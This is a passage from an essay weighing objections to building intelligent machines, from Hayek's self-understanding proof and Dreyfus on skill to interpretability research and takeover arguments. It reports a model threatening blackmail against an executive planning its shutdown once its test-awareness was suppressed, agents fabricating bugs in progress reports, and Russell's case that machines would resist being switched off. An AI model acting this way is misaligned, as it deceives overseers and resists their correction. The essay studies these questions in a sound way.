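The objection does not prove too much, because Humphrys identifies a real difference between machines and our ancestors, who had an empty planet. He is probably also right that a human who grew up with no culture would not achieve much. But his claim that machines need to develop their own culture is doubtful. Humphrys thought they could not borrow ours. A robot's body and senses would be so unlike a human's, he argued, that any ideas we tried to give it would probably not work, and each robot would have to learn its own internal language from scratch.

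Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have since drawn on a great deal of it. They learn mainly from text that people have written, including the books in which Humphrys thought much of our intelligence was stored. They need no living space beyond the data centres that house them, and copying one takes far less time than raising a child. Humphrys thought that machines would have to learn to move about like animals before they could learn to talk, but machines could discuss almost any subject before any could reliably tidy a kitchen.

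Humphrys's prediction that we won't see "full AI" in our lifetimes has not yet failed, and he could reply that a machine that has only read about the world still lacks something animals have. But that would be a different objection, about what machines can learn from text rather than a shortage of room on the planet.

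## Can intelligent beings understand intelligence, and must they in order to build it?

The fourth premise of the feasibility argument is that people can either find out how brains produce intelligence or reach the same result another way. The first half contradicts a well-known saying that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be "so simple that we couldn't".

Most people who repeat the saying credit it to Emerson Pugh. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book, *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Pugh opened a chapter with it and credited it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, "around 1938". O'Toole found nothing earlier in print, so the date depends on the son's memory about forty years later. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson. Quotewise's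 *If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it* names the wrong Pugh, the IBM engineer Emerson W. Pugh, who was at most nine in 1938. Weschler, in *A Commonplace Book*, gives a paraphrase, in which we would be "too simple to understand it", and credits it to "David Eagleman, among many others".

The son doesn't seem to have taken the saying as a reason to give up. Pugh (1979) wrote that the same book had introduced his theory of the brain's fundamental design, which he called a "value-driven decision system". He thought he could discover the brain's basic design, which is consistent with his father's view that nobody would ever understand the brain completely.

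### The design and the finished brain

Understanding a brain could mean knowing the general principles on which it works, or knowing everything about its state at a given moment. The saying is more plausible in the second sense. If I had a complete picture of my brain in my head, the picture would have to include itself, and a picture of that picture, and so on without end. But nobody needs such a picture to build an intelligent machine. Engineers who build a car engine know how it works without knowing where each molecule of petrol is.

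A brain's design takes far less information to record than its finished state. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome fits in 775 megabytes. A human brain has 10¹⁴ or more synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or some 450 terabytes in total, nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even one bit per synapse, enough to record whether it is strong or weak, would take 16,000 times as much space as the genome.

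The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections. We inherit something closer to instructions for growing a brain, and development and experience supply the rest. Identical twins end up with different brains even though they start with almost exactly the same genome.

A small design can still be hard to understand, because short instructions can have consequences that nobody can work out by reading them. The 775-megabyte figure also leaves out whatever the egg cell contributes, and a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. The arithmetic shows only that someone could know the whole inherited design without knowing anything like the whole state of a brain.

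We also have trouble understanding brains far simpler than our own. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but they still can't use it to predict everything the worm will do. Humans are far more complex than worms, so a lack of complexity on our part doesn't explain this. The map, like most wiring maps, leaves out much of what each connection does. Biologists are missing far more of this information about the human brain, which may be enough to explain why we don't understand it yet.

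### Hayek's proof

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to prove that it is logically impossible for a brain to fully explain its own operations. To explain something, he argued, a brain has to build a model of it, and building a model is a way of classifying things. He then argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies. A machine that sorts objects by length, for example, has to respond differently to many lengths, although each object has only one. If the objects can differ in ten yes-or-no properties, the machine has to tell apart 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of object. It would follow that a brain can explain only things less complex than itself. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't fully explain itself either.

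But Hayek measures the complexity of the object and the machine differently. He measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and a machine's by the number of different classes it can distinguish. Ten on-off switches are enough to represent all 1,024 kinds, so if we count switches the way Hayek counts an object's properties, the machine needs a complexity of only ten to represent objects with a complexity of ten. Some systems can also contain a complete description of themselves. For example, programs known as quines print their own full text without looking it up anywhere.

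Hayek's distinction between explaining a principle and explaining the details is more useful than his proof. We may know exactly how waves form on water, he says, and still never be able to predict the shape of a particular wave on the ocean. He thought we could likewise understand in general terms how the brain works, but could never use our own brains to predict in detail what they will do.

Hayek also saw that this didn't rule out building one. He wrote that knowing the principle might enable us to build a machine that fully reproduced the action of the brain and could even predict what a brain would do. He saw no contradiction in people designing a machine that explained what they could not explain without it. So even if his proof had worked, it would not have been an objection to intelligent machines.

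He also did not think the limit showed that the mind is more than a physical system. *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2013) quotes his argument that if the mind is a causal system, we should expect exactly the difficulties we meet when we try to explain it. So the difficulties that people cite as evidence against the second premise, that brains are physical, are ones the premise would lead us to expect.

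### Who is "we"?

The saying also doesn't specify whether one person has to do the understanding or many people can share it. One person's brain may be too small to hold a theory of the brain, but scientists work together, write things down and use computers. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem similarly observed in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that no living person understood how every device in an industrial society worked, but people collectively did, because somebody understood each device.

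An extreme example from mathematics is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of every finite group of symmetries. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to more than ten thousand pages, and perhaps nobody has read all of it. Other mathematicians use the result all the time.

A community can build something that no single member fully understands, as happens with airliners. One could still object that if no individual understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, then nobody understands it, and a gap is easier to overlook when understanding is spread over many people. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the project, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but part of it was missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith didn't fill the gap until 2004, with more than 1,200 further pages.

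*Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) applies Hayek's account of how a brain produces knowledge to science as a whole, and argues that scientific knowledge is not simply the sum of what individuals contribute. Hayek himself said that a more complex brain could explain ours, and he gave no reason why many brains, working together with libraries and computers, couldn't do so too.

### Questions we may be unable to answer

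More people and more paper wouldn't help if humans lacked the right concepts. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A monkey, for example, can't grasp the idea of an electron. McGinn thinks human minds are closed to whatever it is about the brain that produces consciousness. We find only experiences when we look inward and only neurons when we look at brains, and he thinks neither source can give us a concept that connects the two. He still thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that a different sort of mind might find the explanation obvious.

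The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons. They can't understand the question, let alone the answer, whereas we can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. This weakens the comparison with monkeys, but it doesn't refute McGinn, because being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that we can answer it. Evolution shaped our minds for survival and reproduction, so it would be surprising if they could understand everything.

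But McGinn's argument is about consciousness, while the feasibility argument is about what a machine can do. Researchers have already explained a good deal about how physical systems can play chess, recognise faces or find a route through a city. Anyone who extends cognitive closure to intelligence needs a separate reason to think that the abilities they haven't explained lie beyond our concepts. Even if those abilities do, that wouldn't show that we can't build them, because evolution produced brains without having any concepts.

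Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, found another kind of limit. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), he imagined a scientist who could predict everything about your brain. Suppose she shows you a prediction of your brain's state at noon. Your beliefs are part of that state, so believing the prediction changes your brain and may make the prediction wrong. She could look for a prediction that would come true if you believed it, but its truth would then depend on your believing it, so you would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of your brain's future state that you would be right to believe and wrong to reject.

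The argument seems sound, and MacKay used it to defend free will against the idea that the brain is a mechanism. But it limits science only very narrowly. The scientist could be right every time if she kept the prediction to herself, and you could read it the next day and agree with all of it. The argument doesn't limit what other people can know about your brain, or what you can know about how brains work in general.

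### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus thought the difficulty lay in the nature of skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart argued that people use rules mainly as beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor specified, while an experienced driver changes gear when it feels right and usually can't say why. In one of their experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The Dreyfuses concluded that an expert recognises what a situation calls for rather than working it out from rules.

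In the 1980s, Dreyfus's objection applied to the "expert systems" industry, in which engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules for a computer. If the specialists weren't following rules, the interviews could never capture what made them experts. Many of these systems did useful work in narrow areas, but they failed on cases their rules didn't cover, much as Dreyfus would have predicted.

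The chess experiment shows less than the Dreyfus brothers thought. Kaplan can hardly have been calculating consciously, but his brain may have been following rules he couldn't have stated. And even if no list of rules could capture an expert's skill, a machine might acquire it as the expert did, from examples and practice. The brothers considered this too, and wrote in 1988 that an artificial neural network might need a human-like body, with human needs and emotions, before it could generalise from experience as people do. That doubt was at least partly mistaken, since today's language models have no bodies and still handle many questions that no one has asked before. The brothers' claim about rules has held up much better. Programmers never managed to write down what it takes to hold an ordinary conversation, and the machines that can now hold one learned how from examples.

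### Building without understanding

People have often made things they couldn't explain. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and people flew before they had a full theory of flight. Dog breeders are a closer parallel because they were altering behaviour. They produced dogs that herd sheep and dogs that guard them without knowing what a gene or a neuron was. They needed only a source of variety and the ability to tell a better dog from a worse one.

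Alan Turing had a similar plan for machines. In 1950 he proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to write an adult's mind directly. His 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* described how the education might work. The machine would keep a record of the situations it had met, what it did in them and how things turned out. When it met a similar situation, it would look up the earlier ones and prefer whatever had turned out well. A schoolmaster would indicate which outcomes were good or bad using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

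Turing did not allow the schoolmaster to know in detail how the machine worked. A mechanic could repair it or return it to an earlier state, but could not take part in the teaching. The rule was meant to prevent fraud, since someone who knew the machine well could choose lessons that made it assemble itself into a form he had planned in advance. Turing thought this almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He said the rule wouldn't apply while people were still experimenting. But the test makes sense only if a teacher can succeed without knowing what is going on inside the pupil, as teachers of children always have.

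Lem went further and expected engineers to produce "black boxes", devices that would work although nobody, not even society as a whole, understood how. He pointed out that everyone already uses one, because we think with our brains without knowing what procedure they follow.

A modern neural network is much like the devices Lem described. To train a language model, engineers start with a large collection of random numbers, called weights. The program reads a piece of text, uses the weights to predict what comes next, and compares the prediction with the actual text. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weight accordingly. After an enormous number of repetitions, the predictions are good. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

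The engineers understand every step of this procedure, and the code for it can be short. In nanoGPT, a teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the network and the training loop take about 300 lines each, on top of standard software libraries. That is enough to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Nobody chose any of those weights, and nobody can tell what a particular one is for by looking at it. The short program produces the weights much as a comparatively short genome produces a brain, except that people wrote the program.

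Training does require some understanding. Researchers had to discover which kinds of network learn well, and they need data and a way to score the results. But it is much easier to recognise a good translation than to explain how to produce one, and recognising it is enough for training.

### What researchers can read inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to find out what training has produced. Unlike brain scientists, they can record every number in the network, change any of them, and run the same input again as often as they like.

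Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced hidden steps of reasoning in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model, as well as how the model planned rhymes and handled several languages, according to *J-Space* (2026). It also examined how the model added 36 and 59, and found that one path through the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. Like Dreyfus's experts, the model could do the task but could not correctly explain how it did it. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

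In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported a more general finding. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents each position in the text by a long list of numbers, h. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes in h at one layer affect the numbers at the final layer, from which the network determines the next word. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

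J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

With J, they can translate the numbers at a middle layer into a ranked list of words that those numbers generally make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging separates this general tendency from the numbers' effect in one particular text. They call the method the Jacobian lens and use "J-space" for the patterns it picks out.

They then tested whether the network uses these patterns. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers with the lens. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they replaced the "France" pattern with the one for "China", the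 model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to those for China, so all four must have drawn on the same pattern.

Other abilities don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the contents of the J-space altogether, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

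Anthropic emphasises that nobody designed this arrangement, which emerged during training. It resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the human brain has, a small shared channel from which many specialised systems can read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop that theory, see several close similarities. Anthropic was studying its own products, so it is useful that Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a different model.

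The finding also gave the researchers a new way to change a model. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. The average dishonesty score of its progress reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the J-space patterns for words about ethics and reflection that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing such patterns undid only part of the improvement.

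Most of the network remains unexplained. According to Anthropic, the J-space never contains more than a few dozen concepts at once, and over nine-tenths of the network's internal activity happens outside it. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, but not how the network relates them. The lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and some of its lists make no sense even in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what makes a concept enter the J-space, and they can't predict in general which tasks will use it.

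These gaps can matter in practice. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, and it never did. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and others like them, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour had depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which its makers could not have learned from the behaviour alone.

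In Hayek's terms, interpretability researchers have explained a few principles of these networks and very little of the detail. Their progress has been slow even with complete access to the networks, which suggests that a full account of the human brain is a long way off. But they have made progress, and the networks worked before researchers had any of these explanations.

The self-understanding objection therefore only slightly weakens the feasibility argument. It makes complete knowledge of a brain's state seem unattainable, but the fourth premise doesn't require such knowledge. McGinn's argument gives some reason to doubt that people will understand everything about the mind, which makes the first half of the premise less certain. But the second half no longer depends on the first, because people can train a machine to do things they can't explain how to do. Limits on self-understanding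 can't settle whether training can produce a machine more intelligent than humans.

But engineers who build a machine without knowing how it works will find it harder to predict what it will do. And if people can build the machine before they discover how intelligence works, the survival premise must also cover their surviving the machine long enough to make that discovery.

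## Would discovering how intelligence works destroy its discoverers?

One argument for intelligent machines starts from the premise that intelligence works in some way and that people can find out how. Once they know, they can use the knowledge to build an intelligent machine, unless something stops them. The discovery itself would stop them if it destroyed them before they could use it, but we know of no reason it would, so the argument concludes that they can build the machine.

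The survival premise is that discovering how intelligence works does not remove the discoverers before they can use the discovery. It usually goes unstated because it seems obvious. But some research does kill researchers. The chemists Paulin Louyet and Jérôme Nicklès died after trying to isolate fluorine, which is extremely poisonous. Other chemists were still alive, and one of them, Henri Moissan, isolated it in 1886. The survival premise would fail only if the discovery removed everyone who could use it before any of them did.

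### Does explaining intelligence abolish it?

In 1961 James Slagle, a student at MIT, wrote a program that solved calculus problems about as well as a good first-year student. Many people then thought this took intelligence. Software on an ordinary laptop now does it better, and hardly anybody calls that software intelligent. AI researchers call this change of view the AI effect. Turing had noticed something similar in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that people who doubt a machine could, say, learn from experience or use words properly are rarely impressed by a description of how it could. Because the method must be mechanical, they think it is "really rather base".

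If people always stopped calling something intelligent once they could explain it, then by definition no machine we understood could be intelligent. Humans would also stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained human intelligence, and that would include the neuroscientists themselves.

Discovering how intelligence works would leave the ability intact, even if we stopped calling it intelligence. In the 1820s and 1830s the American army surgeon William Beaumont studied digestion in Alexis St Martin, who had a permanent hole in his stomach from a gunshot. Beaumont lowered food through the hole on a silk string, pulled it out at intervals to examine it, and concluded that digestion was a chemical process. St Martin went on digesting his meals for another half century. If someone explained how mathematicians find proofs, mathematicians would go on finding them, and so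 would any machine that used the same method.

People sometimes have good reason to think less of a performance once they know how it was produced. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Bostrom later suggested that a Watson that had absorbed the Library of Congress would be at least weakly superintelligent. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, replied that Watson was "not advanced AI at all". It applied shallow techniques from the 1990s to a fixed set of documents, without representing what any of them meant, and it won largely because it could press the buzzer faster than a human could.

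Wilks argues that Watson's method would fail at other tasks that require understanding, so his objection isn't just that he can explain Watson. Anyone can test his claim by giving Watson those tasks. If a machine passed every such test, its critics could still call its method lowly, but it would be no less capable.

### A humbling discovery

The discovery might also destroy humanity's standing as the most intelligent species we know of. One response to this is what Turing (1950) called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He said people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of us, and intellectuals most of all, because they value thinking more highly than others do. He did not consider the objection worth refuting and thought consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps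 in the transmigration of souls.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson came close to saying this openly the year before. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes his warning that the idea of machine-like thinking suits "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and erodes the religious beliefs that support good conduct. Even if correct, this warning would show only that the idea is harmful, not that it is false. Jefferson also had a proper argument against thinking machines, that they could never feel anything.

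Turing agreed that the consequences might be unwelcome. In the first of two 1951 BBC radio talks that Gonçalves quotes, on 15 May, he said that even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He pointed out that pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but nobody worries about that because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer, and we assume it would take millions of years. He thought that machines, if they overtook us at all, would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

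Turing ended the second talk, the one about educating a machine, by saying that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines wouldn't die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he thought we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant this. Gonçalves reads it as satire with a serious purpose, aimed at the intellectuals who would fear for their jobs. Turing hoped machines would one day turn these intellectuals into ordinary people. But Gonçalves thinks Turing sincerely believed such machines were possible.

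Dreadful consequences don't make something impossible, as earthquakes show, but they may persuade people not to build the machine. In Butler's novel Erewhon, the inhabitants had destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would one day rule them. A real society that did the same would stop the project without showing that it couldn't have succeeded.

Russell suspects a related motive behind the AI100 report's claim that superhuman robots are probably not possible. He thinks some AI researchers took warnings about superintelligence as an attack on their field and defended the field by saying it would never reach its goal. He replies that nobody can guard against a catastrophe by assuming that human ingenuity will fall short.

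In early 1952, while he was being prosecuted for a homosexual relationship, Turing wrote to a friend that he feared people might one day use this syllogism, which Gonçalves quotes: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think."

Humiliation wouldn't stop the discoverers anyway. Astronomers found out that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and went on doing astronomy.

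### Would the machine kill its makers?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI companies grow their systems by training them, so nobody can choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. They think a superintelligence built this way would almost certainly pursue something other than human welfare. It would use the Earth's matter and energy for that purpose, even if it didn't hate anyone, and people would lose any fight to stop it.

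The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think the danger is imaginary. Pinker says that stories about robots overthrowing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". LeCun says that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation or other destructive emotions unless people build them in. Russell quoted and answered both men in 2019.

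Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, but Russell replies that a machine could seek survival and power without anyone building in those drives. A switched-off machine will fail at almost any objective, so a machine that pursues almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off. More money, power and knowledge would also help with most objectives. The machine could therefore seek power as a means to something harmless, such as calculating more digits of pi.

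The Anthropic blackmail test gives Russell some support. Nobody had deliberately given Claude Sonnet 4.5 an instinct for self-preservation, yet it sometimes threatened the executive who planned to shut it down. But it had learned from human writing, in which people in danger often make threats, so it may have been imitating them rather than protecting an objective. Either explanation weakens LeCun's assurance, because in both cases the behaviour appears without anyone choosing it.

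Pinker also argues that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will remove any serious risks from AI. Russell cites Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming as failures of that culture, and says that when it works, it consists of people pointing out what might go wrong. If it did remove the risks from AI, that would be partly because engineers had worried about them, which Pinker advises against.

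The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks the scenario is incoherent. He says a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal we had set it would have to understand that it was causing us problems. Russell agrees that it might understand this, but says it would have no reason to stop unless its goal included avoiding those problems. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, doesn't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom makes the general claim, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

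Wilks complains that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence's hostile values would come from. He says most religions have worshipped the creator of humanity, so a superintelligence might feel the same way about its own creators, even if it knew they were less intelligent. The comparison is weak, because worshippers generally believe their creator is far wiser and more powerful than they are. Russell's argument also holds if the machine is merely indifferent to humans.

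Wilks's other questions are harder to answer. He asks why a superintelligence should keep the same final goals for ever, when people change theirs as circumstances change and any living thing with fixed goals would probably die out. He also asks why several superintelligences should fight until only one was left, when cooperating with equals is itself a mark of intelligence. Russell's argument is strongest for a machine with one fixed objective, which is how engineers usually thought about AI when he wrote. A machine with shifting or conflicting goals would have less reason to defend any one of them. But its goals could shift away from ours as easily as towards them, and several superintelligences might cooperate with each other but not with us.

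The sceptics therefore give good reasons to doubt that everyone would certainly die, but much weaker reasons to expect that we would be safe.

Good was hopeful about the first ultraintelligent machine, which he called the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a strange safeguard, since we would be relying on the machine's advice about how to restrain it. We could trust that advice only if the machine were already docile, and then we would hardly need it.

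Good also expected the makers to understand the machine they wanted to be docile, because he thought that designing such a machine would require us to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Engineers can train a machine without that understanding.

### A fatal success is still a success

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, somebody will build a superintelligence unless they are prevented, and it will kill us all. Their argument can't show that superintelligence is impossible, because it depends on somebody building one.

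Only a disaster that came before the machine was finished could keep people from building it. For example, countries racing to build the first one might start a nuclear war, or an unfinished system might help somebody design a pathogen that causes a pandemic. The system wouldn't have to be more intelligent than humans to do that much harm, since the smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people and has no intelligence.

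Even that kind of disaster wouldn't show that the machine is impossible in principle. If everyone died the day before the engineers finished it, the laws of physics would still allow it. The machine would be impossible in practice only if the disaster were bound to happen however carefully people worked, and nobody has shown that it is. An avoidable war would be what Chalmers calls a defeater, something that stops people from using an ability they have.

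The inference also fails in the other direction, because someone who accepts every premise of the feasibility argument has learned only that people can build an intelligent machine, not what it will do afterwards. People can be optimistic about the technology without being optimistic about the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, are so alarmed because they are among the firmest believers that superintelligence is possible.

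### Nobody has died of it yet

Scientists have studied the brain for centuries and have tried to build intelligent machines since the 1950s. The human race is still here, which might seem good evidence for the survival premise. Russell reports hearing a similar argument from AI researchers, who said that no machine has ever killed millions of people, so by induction none ever will.

The discovery isn't complete, so our survival so far doesn't show that completing it is safe. If the danger comes from learning the last part of how intelligence works, or from a machine more capable than any that exists, we would have survived this far anyway.

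The other problem is that if the discovery had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as evidence against the premise. The same selection effect makes it hard to judge from our own existence how easily intelligence evolves.

Our record has some value as evidence, because the selection effect hides only disasters that leave no survivors. If learning about intelligence were dangerous in the way explosives are, we would expect to find ruined laboratories and dead researchers. Their absence is some evidence against a danger that grows gradually as we learn more, but it can't rule out one that does no harm until it kills everyone.

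### An argument from being human

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Toby Pereira (2017) argues that we can learn something about the future from the fact that we are human. His argument builds on the Self-Sampling Assumption, by which you reason as if you were a random observer of your kind and so can draw conclusions about the others from your own case. For example, if a gene has two variants and you know which one you have but not which is common, you should bet that yours is the common one.

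If "your kind" includes every conscious being, the assumption implies that you would almost certainly not be human, because animals vastly outnumber people. Pereira therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He suggests that a human mind counts for much more than a mouse's, just as water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, although there are more countries than oceans.

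He then argues as follows:

1. If we create one superintelligence, many will follow.
2. If there are many, most of the consciousness that ever exists will be theirs.
3. We should expect to be fairly typical samples of consciousness, so most of it probably isn't theirs.
4. Therefore we will probably not create a superintelligence.

Made-up numbers can show how powerful the argument would be. Suppose human minds account for half of all consciousness if superintelligences never exist, and for a millionth of it if they do. Suppose also that you first think the two futures equally likely. You are 500,000 times as likely to find yourself human in the first future as in the second, so the odds against superintelligence rise to 500,000 to 1, even though you have learned nothing about computers.

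Pereira adds that the argument also makes human-level AI less likely, though less drastically. Similarly, learning that a road is under 100 miles long should make you less confident that it is at least 10 miles long.

He accepts that the argument doesn't identify what would stop us. We might destroy ourselves, or the machines might be much harder to build than people imagine. If the argument works, it is some evidence that the survival premise could be false, because our destroying ourselves first is one of the few things that would make its conclusion true. The argument is also about the universe as a whole, where superintelligence would have to be rare but not impossible.

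The argument may not work, for several reasons. It applies only to conscious machines, and a machine could outperform us at everything without being conscious. Pereira answers Searle's Chinese room by comparing computers with brains, but the comparison shows only that a machine might be conscious, while the argument requires most superintelligences to be conscious.

The weighting is also a problem. Pereira introduces it because without it humans would be very untypical, which would count against the argument's underlying assumption. He admits that nobody knows whether it makes us typical enough, and suggests measuring the size of a mind with integrated information theory, which assigns a number to how conscious a system is. But according to that theory, an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. By that measure, human minds would still be typical even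 if the galaxy were full of superintelligences running on digital hardware.

Pereira borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie to defend reasoning about people who don't exist yet. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand people in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, even though the five thousand might not be alive yet. This seems right, but in Leslie's example you know how many people will get emeralds, whereas nobody knows how many superintelligences there will be, which is what Pereira is trying to work out.

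The argument also depends on rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption, under which futures with more observers start out more likely. If both made-up futures have the same number of humans, the one with superintelligences contains 500,000 times as much consciousness. Someone who accepts the assumption and counts observers by Pereira's weights would at first think that future 500,000 times as likely as the other. Finding that they are human would then bring the odds back to even. Since philosophers disagree about the assumption, Pereira's argument can at most make someone slightly less confident that superintelligence will come.

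### The bomb and the atmosphere

Scientists have at least once tried to work out in advance whether an invention would kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. The energy released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's later remark that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

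Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute," according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. He also told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that it was "absolutely clear" before the first test that ignition would not happen. But Physics Today points out that nobody had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei react, so the physicists could not strictly rule it out. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee only that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea, according to Time.

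The first test took place in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller didn't write a full report on the question at Los Alamos until 1946, according to Physics Today. The report came too late for the first atomic bombs but before the first hydrogen bomb test.

The three scientists compared how fast fusing nuclei would add energy to a region of hot air with how fast the electrons there would lose energy as radiation, most of which would escape because air is transparent to it. The fire could spread only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the most dangerous plausible value. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although at about a hundred billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times as large.

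To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to use up some 1,500 tonnes of fissile material, even if all its energy went into the air. The first test bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

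The fear that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere was never a reason to think the bomb was impossible, since only a working bomb could have done it. If one had, nobody could have learned from the result, so only a calculation made beforehand could have helped.

Such calculations can still go wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would take almost no part in the reaction. A similar omission in the calculation about the atmosphere could have been fatal.

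Nobody has even a doubtful calculation of this kind for superintelligence. The Los Alamos scientists knew which two quantities to compare, and they could be cautious by overestimating one of them. Nobody knows which quantities would show that a machine more intelligent than its makers will leave them alive, and a trained network's makers can't read its goals from its weights. Russell says that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take, as well as on how far off the danger is. If astronomers found that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start working on a solution.

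## Can a maker build something more intelligent than itself?

Many people believe nothing can be greater than whatever produced it. If that is true of intelligence, the most intelligent machine people could build would be their equal.

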